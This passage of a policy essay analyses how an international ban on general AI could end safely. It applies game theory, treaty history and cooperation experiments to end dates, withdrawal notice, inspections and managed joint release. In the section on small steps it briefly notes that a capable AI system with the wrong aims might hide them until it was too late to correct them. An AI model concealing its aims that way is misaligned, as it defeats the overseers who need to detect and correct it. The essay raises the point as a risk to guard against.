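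The end date did matter in another way. Keeping the limits in force required a decision from both governments, during a war and after the treaty's only permitted extension had been used, whereas a treaty of indefinite length would have continued unless one of them left. China's nuclear buildup also made the decision harder. The Pentagon estimates that China has nearly tripled its stockpile since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and will reach about 1,000 by 2030. An American government willing to accept the old limits therefore had less reason to renew them with Russia alone. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same difficulty if a third country began catching up during its term.

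### The cases compared

| Agreement | Did the parties foresee the end? | What did they do beforehand? | Was it lawful? | Did the expected end cause the collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Yes, at least two years ahead | Britain and Japan designed battleships; Japan ordered ships it could convert | Mostly | No, but it set the date |
| Test moratorium | There was no end date after 1959 | The Soviet Union prepared its test sites in secret | Yes, until it tested | Probably not |
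| Iran deal | Yes, in stages from 2025 to 2041 | The United States left in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 | Disputed | Perhaps in part |
| New START | Yes, five years ahead | Russia suspended inspections; both kept warheads in reserve | Reserves yes, suspension disputed | No, but nobody renewed it |

In these four cases, no government is known to have secretly built forbidden weapons in the last months to be ahead when the limits ended. When governments prepared for the end, they mostly did so lawfully. This record is some evidence against the idea that a known end date makes an agreement unravel from the start, and fairly good evidence that governments will use whatever the text does not restrict, such as ship designs, naval tenders or stored warheads.

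Four agreements are weak evidence, though, especially when people remember them because of how they ended. Two agreements with less dramatic endings, which get little attention, would make end dates look almost harmless if taken alone. The first START treaty expired in December 2009, and the United States and Russia announced that they would continue in its spirit until a successor was ready. New START took effect 14 months later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a fixed first term, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

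Each case also has several competing explanations. Japan's navy, the Berlin crisis, a change of president in Washington and the invasion of Ukraine could each have ended an agreement of any length. Isolating the effect of an end date would require a comparison with similar agreements that had none, and some of those have also failed. Finke's survey includes two agreements of unlimited duration, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which is still in force. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme in violation of the convention, as Boris Yeltsin admitted when he was Russia's president. Other permanent bans have lasted, including the one on mining in Antarctica, so duration alone explains little.

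The evidence has another gap, as the Soviet biological programme illustrates, because historians can count only the violations that somebody discovered or confessed to. A short secret project just before an end date, the kind that would matter most for AI, might leave few traces if everyone began the same work openly a few months later.

### How AI differs

In all four cases, the parties could see only some of what mattered and had to guess the rest. They could see a ship's keel without knowing the plans for the ship. They could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union prepared for it in secret. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside one missile, so New START used inspectors.

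General AI is most like the missile. Most of the chips are in data centres that Astral Codex Ten compares to small cities, each using a power plant's worth of electricity. These are about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but nobody can tell from outside what the chips are doing. If a government stopped inspections three years before the end of an AI ban, as Russia did under New START, its rivals could still find the buildings but would know very little about the work inside.

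AI development is also much faster. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the Yamato did not join the fleet until December 1941. Even the Soviet test series needed years of analysis before it could produce better weapons. Under an AI ban, the data centres may already exist when the limits end or a government breaks them, so work could start without building anything first. Two years' notice gave Britain time to design a battleship in reply to Japan's. The four months that Finke suggests for an AI agreement would leave much less time to respond.

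The largest difference between those agreements and a ban on general AI is how much a head start could matter. Britain could have ordered more battleships if it had fallen a year behind, and the United States did resume testing. Neither had to fear that a rival's first success would leave it unable to respond. If one government's lead in general AI could leave others unable to respond, earlier powers' compliance in the last months of their agreements would be a weak guide, because none of them was giving up a chance at such a lead.

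## Leaving the end date uncertain

For five years, the parties to New START knew the day it would end. The parties to an AI ban could leave the end date open, for instance by agreeing to a ban of unlimited duration that any party may withdraw from. No year would then be certain to be the last, so a government that cheated would always risk losing future years of restraint. How much this risk deters cheating depends on how likely the ban is to continue.

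### How likely the next year has to be

Let q be the weight a government gives to another year of the ban. It is the chance that the ban will still be in force next year, multiplied by the value the government places on next year's payoff relative to this year's. If both are 95 per cent, q is about 0.9.

With the payoffs of the earlier three-year example, breaking the ban brings 3.2 instead of 2.5 for one year, followed by a race worth 1.0 a year. Keeping the ban is the better choice if

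q ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

A government deciding whether to cheat can ignore what happens after the restart, as long as that would be the same either way. The requirement for keeping a ban with an uncertain end date is quite mild. A ban with an even chance of ending each year lasts two years on average, and two patient governments could keep it. In theory, the same governments could not keep a ban that they knew would last exactly three years.

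A larger prize makes the requirement stricter. If a breakout brings a single payoff of W, and a race follows, restraint holds as long as

W ≤ (2.5 − q) / (1 − q)

| Weight on another year (q) | Largest breakout payoff that restraint can withstand |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 |

News that the ban may soon end can therefore weaken restraint even if nobody has set a date. Suppose a breakout is worth 10 and q is 0.9, so both governments comply with the ban. Then a laboratory reports good progress on alignment, officials start talking about a restart, and q falls to 0.5. The limit drops from 16 to 4, so the breakout becomes worthwhile.

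The drop is smaller if the governments expect the uncertainty to pass. If q is 0.5 for one year and then returns to 0.9, the limit for that year is 10. A government might therefore keep the ban through one risky review but not through several in a row.

Both formulas assume that the rival survives a breakout and can race afterwards. If one breakout would permanently decide the contest, W has to include every later year of supremacy and could exceed any limit in the table.

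### Cheating when the restart could come in any month

A government that only wants a head start can wait until a few months before the restart to begin secret work, if it knows the date. If it doesn't, it has to run the project all the time or risk having nothing when the ban lifts.

The earlier calculation of how early to start can be extended to this case, again with purely illustrative numbers. As before, inspectors find the project at a rate of m per month, discovery wipes out the lead and costs F, and each month of lead is worth g. Now let the restart come at a constant rate of r per month. The project continues until the restart or its discovery, whichever comes first. The expected value of the lead is gr/(r + m)², and the expected penalty is Fm/(r + m). The project is worth starting if

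r / (r + m) > mF / g

If that is true, the government does best to start immediately, and otherwise it does best never to start. In the table, g is 1.

| Average time to discovery | Penalty (F) | If the date is known, start this long before it | If the date is uncertain, start at once when the expected wait is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 5 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 20 months | 10 | 10 months | 20 months |
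| 20 months | 5 | 15 months | 60 months |
| 40 months | 10 | 30 months | 120 months |

With the numbers in the second row, a government under a fixed five-year ban would cheat for the last ten months. If the ban had no end date but both sides expected it to last another five years, neither would cheat. With the numbers in the last row, however, a fixed five-year ban would hold for 30 months, while a ban that might end at any time, after five years on average, would fail on the first day. An uncertain date therefore helps only if inspections and penalties are already fairly strong.

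Even then, restraint can end suddenly. If news cut the expected wait in the second row from five years to 18 months, both governments would immediately start secret projects.

### When the end keeps getting closer

An uncertain end loses much of its advantage if the treaty sets a latest possible date, because backward induction can start from that date. Even without a latest date, the end can become steadily more likely, for instance if alignment research makes regular progress. *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) studies games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero but never reaches it. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1999) restates those results for two kinds of game.

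In one kind of game, players have a limited set of choices, such as keeping or breaking a ban, and a single round has only one equilibrium. Suppose the ban has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first year, 80 per cent in the second, and so on down to 30 per cent in the seventh and less after that. Ignoring impatience, q falls below 0.32 in year seven and stays there, so both governments break the ban that year. In year six, the 40 per cent chance of another year would normally be enough to keep them from breaking it, but year seven would now bring only a race. They therefore break the ban in year six too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier year. In theory, the ban fails from the start, even though it had only a 6 per cent chance of reaching year seven.

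In the other kind of game, players can choose any degree of restraint. When both sides are racing flat out, slowing down slightly costs a government almost nothing but gives its rival a noticeable benefit. The prospect of a little restraint next year can therefore support more restraint this year. Bernheim and Dasgupta proved that some restraint is possible only if the chance of continuing falls slowly enough, which means that this sum must not run off to minus infinity:

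ln(δ₁)/2 + ln(δ₂)/4 + ln(δ₃)/8 + …

Here δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the chances of continuing in successive rounds. A chance that halves every year still passes this test. It would fail if each chance were the square of the one before, falling from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent, then 0.000001 per cent, and so on. Almost any realistic decline is therefore slow enough, but the result guarantees only some restraint, possibly very little.

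An AI ban has features of both games. A government can break the ban a little, by moving a few researchers or slightly exceeding a limit, but a breakout that wins the contest is all or nothing. The unraveling in the first game also requires both governments to know when the chance of another year will fall too low. They would probably disagree about when, so the ban is unlikely to collapse on the first day.

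Cooperation can fail even if the chance of continuing never approaches zero. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, the game has no last round, and the chance of continuing starts near certainty and declines towards one half. Each player gets 2 points a round when both cooperate and nothing when both betray. If betraying a cooperator is worth 4 points, players can cooperate from the start, provided that the decline is slow. If it is worth 5, they betray each other in every round, however slow the decline. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the length of a game matters less than whether players will still have enough to lose in its final phase.

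### Experiments with random endings

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether people cooperate more when the end is random. The 390 subjects were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and none of them met the same partner in two games. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds, which Dal Bó set to the average length of the random games. For example, a game with a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so the matching fixed game had four rounds.

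The table leaves out the first three games under each rule, when the students were still learning.

| Game | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two | Cooperation in round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random end, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 13% |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | – |
| Random end, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 11% |

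The difference was already there in round one, when both groups could expect the same number of rounds, and it grew as the students played more games. In the games of exactly four rounds, cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the students' first game to 21 per cent in their tenth, while in the matching games with a random end it rose from 40 to 46 per cent. But even with a random end and a three-in-four chance of continuing, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds.

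Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs that differed only slightly. By the formula for q, cooperation needs at least a 0.45 chance that the game will continue with one set and 0.54 with the other. When the chance was 0.5, both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds with the first set and 3 per cent with the second. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) supports this result. Each subject played between 23 and 77 games, and where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience.

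Normann and Wallace (2004) found a weaker effect in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*. Forty pairs of students at Royal Holloway, University of London, each played one long game. Ten pairs knew that the game would last 22 rounds, and another ten knew only that it would last at least 22. For the other 20 pairs, the game continued after round 22 with a probability of either one in six or five in six.

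| What the players knew | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| Exactly 22 rounds | 41.8% |
| At least 22 rounds | 51.1% |
| At least 22, then a 1 in 6 chance of each further round | 60.0% |
| At least 22, then a 5 in 6 chance of each further round | 61.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In theory, cooperation in this game requires the chance of the game continuing to be at least 0.31, nearly the same as for the example ban. Cooperation should therefore have been possible with a chance of five in six but not with one in six, yet the two groups behaved almost identically. However, cooperation dropped significantly in the last three rounds only in the group that knew when the game would end.

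The journal version, Normann and Wallace's *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner’s dilemma* (2012), again reports no significant effect on average cooperation. It suggests that people may need practice before backward induction influences them much.

The two designs differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. With ten pairs per group, even a gap between 42 and 60 per cent could be due to chance. Normann and Wallace's game could end at random only after 22 guaranteed rounds, whereas a game in Dal Bó's Los Angeles experiment could end after any round. Dal Bó's students also played up to 30 games, so they had time to learn how much the end mattered.

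Governments will not get that practice, so Normann and Wallace's results may be the better guide to how much an uncertain end date would raise cooperation overall. Both experiments suggest it would raise cooperation near the end, when a temporary ban is most at risk.

Reinhard Selten and two co-authors objected to all such experiments in 1997. They argued that students know an experimenter can't go on forever, so the logic of a finite game still applies. Dal Bó replies that a higher chance of continuing should still make students expect more rounds, whatever they believe about how long the experimenter can go on. In a separate test, 93 per cent of students guessed the average length of a random game correctly or too low, so overestimating the length did not cause the extra cooperation. The objection also applies to treaties, since nobody expects one to last forever, but two governments are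 unlikely to share a precise idea of when a treaty will fail.

### Putting an open end into a treaty

A ban could copy the experiments directly. Each year, officials would draw a number in public, and the ban would end if a certain number came up. Governments would have little reason to believe in such a lottery, because they could agree on a new ban if the draw ended the old one while superintelligence still looked deadly, or dissolve the ban by consent if the draw prolonged it after both felt safe. The chance of another year would therefore depend on what the governments wanted. If they did obey the draw, the ban might end by chance at a dangerous moment.

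Treaties usually leave the date open by setting no end date but allowing members to withdraw. Under Article XV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", a phrase also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardized its supreme interests. Because each state judges this for itself, q depends on how likely the other side is to want to leave. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles and had unlimited duration, in 1987, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations.

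Another option is to renew the ban repeatedly for short terms. The first START treaty ran for 15 years, after which the parties could agree to extend it by five. As long as another renewal is always possible, no term is certain to be the last. The risk that the ban will end is concentrated at the renewal dates, but this need not make defection much more tempting. Suppose that a ban comes up for renewal every three years with a 70 per cent chance of success, and that governments value next year's payoffs at 95 per cent of this year's. With the example payoffs, governments can sustain restraint if a breakout is worth no more than 11.7 in the first year of each term and 9.6 in the last. If the same risk were spread evenly, the limit would be 10.6 every year. A cap on the number of renewals, like New START's single extension, makes the final term an ordinary fixed-date ban.

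### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, initially had a limited term and was later extended indefinitely. In the 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators had proposed an unlimited treaty. Italy and West Germany, among others, were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever while a few countries kept theirs. The compromise was a first term of 25 years, starting in 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not list immediate expiry as an option.

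At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1995 conference, Indonesia and several other states proposed extending the treaty in rolling periods of 25 years, which would have given them regular leverage over the nuclear powers. Most members wanted an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the states without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East. The approaching deadline had not driven members away. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 after dismantling its bombs, and France and China joined in 1992.

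The treaty is an encouraging precedent for an AI ban. States that refused to commit permanently signed for 25 years, and most of them wanted to keep the treaty when the term ended. It also mattered that the conference could choose only how to continue the treaty. An AI ban could likewise continue by default after its first term, with the review deciding only for how long. Under Finke's five-year plan, by contrast, a failure to agree can end the limits.

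The comparison has limits. In 1995, a majority of the more than 170 members could bind the rest, but the United States and China are very unlikely to let other countries decide this for them. Also, few members were close to building a bomb or expected a decisive advantage from having one a few months early.

### Notice of withdrawal

A right to withdraw can bring back a known end date, because a party that gives notice also announces when it will stop being bound. In February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Its withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and on 18 August it tested a cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. Most of the preparation must have happened while the treaty was in force.

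A government can also exploit the notice period for withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it said that only one day of the notice period remained. Many members of the treaty still don't recognize the withdrawal. An AI ban should include a rule that if a state suspends or cancels its notice, any later notice must run for the full period.

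Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. In a study that Finke cites, about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements have longer notice periods. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty one year. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months.

Short notice leaves less time for a final rush. In the earlier example, a government would start secret work ten months before a known restart; four months' notice would limit it to four months. But short notice favours the country that leaves, because it can prepare lawfully for as long as it likes and give notice when it is ready. Its rivals would then have four months to catch up, but the United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium.

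A year's notice would give rivals more time, but everyone would also know for a year that the end was coming. This is why Scher and colleagues would make the departing state give up its large chip clusters and its machinery for making advanced chips, and cooperate while inspectors certify that it can no longer build dangerous AI. Without such duties, a longer notice period could be worse than a shorter one, at least between two governments that are both ready to race.

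These duties go further than any Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties, and a state determined to leave may ignore them. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but North Korea continued its programme. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a technical alternative, in which new AI chips would stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. If one country left, the others could refuse to renew the licences for its chips. This would work only on chips built with this lock, and only until somebody learned to defeat it.

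### What an open end costs

Every barrier to leaving raises q for the members but makes governments less willing to join, because they are likely to want a plausible exit. Under the terms Scher and colleagues propose, a country that left would lose its most advanced computing industry. A government that is unsure whether the danger is real may find those terms worse than a ban with a fixed end date. A long first term, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years, might persuade such a government to sign, but the government would probably want a much shorter one.

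An uncertain end date should also discourage companies from making the most expensive preparations for a restart, which are the easiest for inspectors to see. Suppose that a ban has a constant chance of ending each month and is expected to last another ten years. The chance of a restart in any given month is then about 1 in 120, so keeping a data centre idle in case the ban ends is worthwhile only if being ready for the restart is worth at least 120 times the monthly cost. If the company knew the end date, it could have the data centre ready for only the last month.

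An uncertain end date would discourage cheap preparations less than expensive ones. A company could keep a small group of researchers working on permitted models and designing the first training run after the ban, at little cost, throughout the ban. If the end date were fixed, it might not start until the last year or two. Governments would also always have reason to look for signs that the other side was about to leave, such as a burst of hiring or a change of tone at a review, and they would sometimes act on false ones.

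## Managed joint release

A government that watches its rival for signs of leaving a ban mostly fears the race that would follow. The parties could agree in advance to replace that race with a joint release, resuming development together under set limits and continued inspection. They could then make the end date public, because a government that cheated in the last year would still risk losing its place in the joint release.

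### A last year with consequences

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) proved that cooperation can last in a game with a known end if a single round has more than one equilibrium and each player does better in one of them than in another. In a long enough game, the players can then achieve, on average, almost any result that gives each of them more than it could secure against hostile opponents. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet these conditions, because mutual betrayal is its only equilibrium.

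In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can last if the end-game could turn out either well for everyone or badly enough for any one player to deter defection in the last few rounds. In earlier rounds, the players can punish each other within the game.

Suppose that a joint release is worth 4 to each government and a race is worth 1. Cheating in the last year of the ban gains 0.7, as in the three-year example. Both governments promise to go ahead with the release if neither has cheated, and to race otherwise. A cheat then gains 0.7 now and loses 3 later. If δ is the weight a government gives to what happens after the ban, it does better to comply when

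3δ ≥ 0.7, or δ ≥ 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23

A government that values the period after the ban at least a quarter as much as the present will therefore comply in the last year, so the backward induction argument, which starts from defection in that year, does not apply.

This assumes that inspectors always catch a cheat. If δ is 0.9, the threat still works if they have at least a 26 per cent chance of catching one. It also deters small violations. By the earlier estimate, deterring a secret project in the last three months would take a lasting penalty of about 0.66, and losing the joint release would be a penalty roughly four times as large. But the threat fails if the prize is large enough. If a breakout were worth 10, the release would have to be worth more than 9.3 to deter it.

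The release must also be stable once it begins. If a government could get a payoff of 5 by racing ahead while its rival kept to the agreed limits, both governments would expect a race regardless of what had happened during the ban. Neither could then threaten to withhold the release.

### A threat that both sides would rather drop

Suppose inspectors catch China cheating a month before the release. The United States has promised to race in response, but racing would bring it 1, and the release is still worth 4. If China apologises and proposes to go ahead as planned, both governments gain by agreeing. If both can foresee this, the promise to race does not deter cheating. Game theorists call this problem renegotiation.

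In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1993) studied which equilibria survive renegotiation. As the game gets longer, the set of average payoffs that players can sustain shrinks either to a single point or to a connected range of efficient results, where no player can do better without making another worse off. In the example, the set shrinks to a single point. Because the governments will always choose 4 each over 1 each, nothing they do during the ban affects what comes after it, and the ban unravels.

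One solution is a punishment that the innocent side prefers to forgiveness. After a violation, the release could go ahead on terms worth 2 to the cheat and 5 to the innocent side. The cheat might, for instance, have to give up some of its chips or resume six months late. The innocent side would have no reason to return to equal terms, and the cheat would still accept 2 rather than race for 1. The cheat stands to lose less than it would under the threat of a race, so δ now has to be at least 0.35.

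Forgiveness may also be harder in practice than in the model. A joint release is worth 4 only if each side believes the other will respect its limits, and a government just caught with a secret project would struggle to convince anyone that it will. A race might then follow even if nobody wanted one as a punishment.

### Raising the limit together

The AI Futures Project's Plan A contains the most detailed design for a joint release. As the United States and China raise the limit on AI capabilities together, everyone in the world would get access to the resulting systems, according to Astral Codex Ten. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Daniel Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that logs from the research data centres would appear online in real time, while customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several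 countries would catch up with the leaders, and by the mid-2030s AI would be more like a commodity.

This design removes most of the value of a lawful head start, because governments have no single restart day to prepare for and a company that gets ahead must soon show its rivals how it did so.

Managed joint release does not resolve Tom Davidson's objection that growing computing power would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, a burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.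 A defector could also immediately use all the methods that companies had published but regulators had judged too dangerous to apply.

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that more chips cannot shorten every experiment. This makes a one-day timeline implausible, but even two months would leave rivals very little time to respond.

A second criticism is that nobody has settled how the two governments would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this half a deal and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It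 argues that the omission is probably not accidental, since any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks openness and the power to retaliate would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true of the ban, which continues if governments can't agree. But they must agree to each increase in the ceiling, so a release without a procedure could stall at the first serious dispute.

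### Small steps

If governments divide the release into small steps, each has less to gain by jumping ahead at any one of them. Suppose ten equal steps replace a single restart, and jumping ahead at one step gains 0.07 instead of 0.7. A government that jumped ahead at any of the first nine steps would also lose the rest of the release. At the tenth it would lose nothing, so in strict theory the backward induction could start again from there. But a lasting penalty only slightly larger than 0.07 would prevent this, and many governments would not take much risk for so small a gain.

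Proceeding in steps also gives researchers time to find mistakes. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some training runs with a different design. He doubts that a few months would be enough, because a capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until it was too late to correct them.

The weakness is that the steps are unlikely to be equal. An AI system that can improve itself could go from one permitted level to far beyond the next without any further decision by its makers. Plan A bans rapid self-improvement until about 2040 for this reason, but its scenario then moves straight to an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, without dividing this largest step into smaller ones.

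### One project for everyone

Governments could instead lift the ban for a single international project and keep it in force for everyone else. The project's members would have no lawful rivals to race against, and inspectors could treat any other general AI project as a violation.

A joint project would still give its members the knowledge they need to cheat. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed that Chinese officials and researchers always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while both countries kept the most advanced research secret from everyone else. Another asked how the deal would stay stable once both governments knew of a very efficient method that each could run in secret. The first reader replied that the main benefit would be delay, and still put the chance of human extinction within three years of such a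 discovery at 95 per cent.

The other problem is that a project with a monopoly on general AI could dominate every country outside it, and whoever controlled the project could dominate its members too. Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or an oligopoly terrible, so Plan A lets many companies reach the frontier and leaves each country to regulate its own companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects Krier's complaint that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error.

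Some critics think Plan A would concentrate power anyway. One reader of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that every plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power, and that they would choose that version. The post itself warns that inspectors' equipment would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo answered that there are degrees of concentration, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, is much less bad than one global dictator. He also thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives. These answers are reasonable as comparisons, but they don't rebut the reader's point about governments' incentives, which applies even more strongly to a single project.

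### Inspections that continue after the restart

In the earlier example, inspectors had only a 15 per cent chance of finding a secret project that began three months before the restart. The next table shows what happens if they continue at the same rate after the restart. It assumes, as before, that the head start is worth 0.12 unless they find the project while the ban is still in force.

| Inspections continue after the restart for | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed to deter |
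|---|---|---|
| No time | 15% | 0.66 |
| One year | 57% | 0.18 |
| Two years | 78% | 0.13 |

An early start would be harder to recognise once everyone was doing similar work. If inspectors were half as likely to find it in any given month after the restart, they would need two years to have the same chance of finding it that the table shows for one year. Companies would also have to keep records of what they did during the ban and let inspectors read them.

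This is probably the cheapest of the remedies, since the inspectors and their equipment would already be in place. It fails if a head start makes a government too powerful to punish, or if its rivals want the benefits of the release too much to pursue past violations. The penalty should therefore benefit the country that enforces it. A transfer of chips would do this, but general sanctions hurt both sides.

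### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A relies on a much harsher threat. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new data centres. The Americans would build theirs in a country such as Mongolia and the Chinese in a country such as Canada, where the other side could seize them. Kokotajlo expects that staff would destroy their chips rather than let the other side capture them.

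Davidson sees three difficulties. Inspectors would have to notice a violation within days, the rival would have to be able to destroy the data centres just as quickly, and it would have to be willing to do so. The last worries him most, and it is an example of the renegotiation problem. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race with everything intact. Mutual destruction would not help China win. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but if both lost everything except their reserve chips, the United States would have ten times as much as China. To prevent a quick recovery, the two would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

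Kokotajlo answers that the cost should be enormous, so that governments use the threat only against something they fear even more. Lesser disputes would go through ordinary diplomacy. He admits that the threat might still fail. A new American president might favour faster development, and companies might claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments might doubt the claim but not be frightened enough to wreck the world economy over it. In that case, he says, the United States "calls their bluff" and everyone else hopes for the best. He still thinks this would be much better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the risk.

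Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would prevent renegotiation, but it would also mean that nobody could stop the destruction after a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a judgement by experts who often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on chips might trigger the destruction deliberately. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that such exposed and valuable targets would tempt each side to strike first. Nuclear deterrence avoids some of this pressure because many nuclear weapons can survive an attack.

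Davidson's alternative, limiting chips instead of algorithms, would be easier to change later. If it proved too risky, governments could add chips, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and partly because plentiful chips would make it easier to use a safe method that was, say, ten times less efficient. For the restart, Davidson's alternative seems better, because governments that wanted to race would first have to build data centres, which takes months and is hard to hide.

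### A ban that waits for its successor

The Antarctic mining ban shows how a treaty can require its members to agree on new rules before lifting the old ones. In 1988, the countries that manage the continent finished a convention to regulate mining there. Australia and France refused to join the following year, and it never took effect. In 1991, the same countries adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which has been in force since January 1998. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

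This ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. Until then, the countries with voting rights, known as consultative parties, can amend the protocol only by unanimous agreement. After that, any of them may call a conference to review it. An amendment would then need the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. To take effect, it would need ratification by three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26 from 1991.

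Article 25 adds that the mining ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. But if the conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and withdraw two years later. Nobody could leave by this route before about 2053.

A ban on general AI could likewise continue until a binding agreement on joint release was in force. The restart would then happen only under agreed rules, and a government that had prepared for a race could not trigger one by blocking the talks, as it could under Finke's five-year plan.

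The Antarctic rule has the opposite weakness, because a single original member can keep the ban in place by refusing to ratify. Governments have found this easy to accept because Antarctic minerals are remote, expensive to extract and of little military importance. A government that saw general AI as the key to its security would probably lose patience sooner, so an AI treaty would need strict conditions on withdrawal as well.

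### A short wait, repeated

Amodei proposes to limit AI building its own successors through a short delay, repeated with each new generation of models. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, which it may increase over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

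The wait would slow AI development only modestly. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

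This also limits the reward for cheating. Gould and Bostock estimate that a company secretly skipping every 60-day wait would gain roughly four months on one that observed them all.

Each wait has a known end, but several features should keep it from unraveling like a ban with an end date. Companies finish their models at different times, so there is no shared restart day on which they all want to be ahead. Each wait is also followed by another, so the agency can punish a cheating company with a longer wait next time. The company's rivals would gain from this, so they would have no reason to ask for leniency. As long as a government enforces the rule, companies don't have to rely on threats against each other.

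One weakness of the wait is that a company can break it without new buildings or training runs, because the forbidden model already exists and staff only have to use it. To have an even chance of catching a violation within 75 days, inspectors would need about five times the discovery rate that the two governments in the earlier example would pay for. With a 14-day wait, they would need 27 times the rate those governments would pay for. The rule would probably depend on the evaluators Amodei wants inside companies, who would have roughly the same access as employees.

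Companies could also release many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement.

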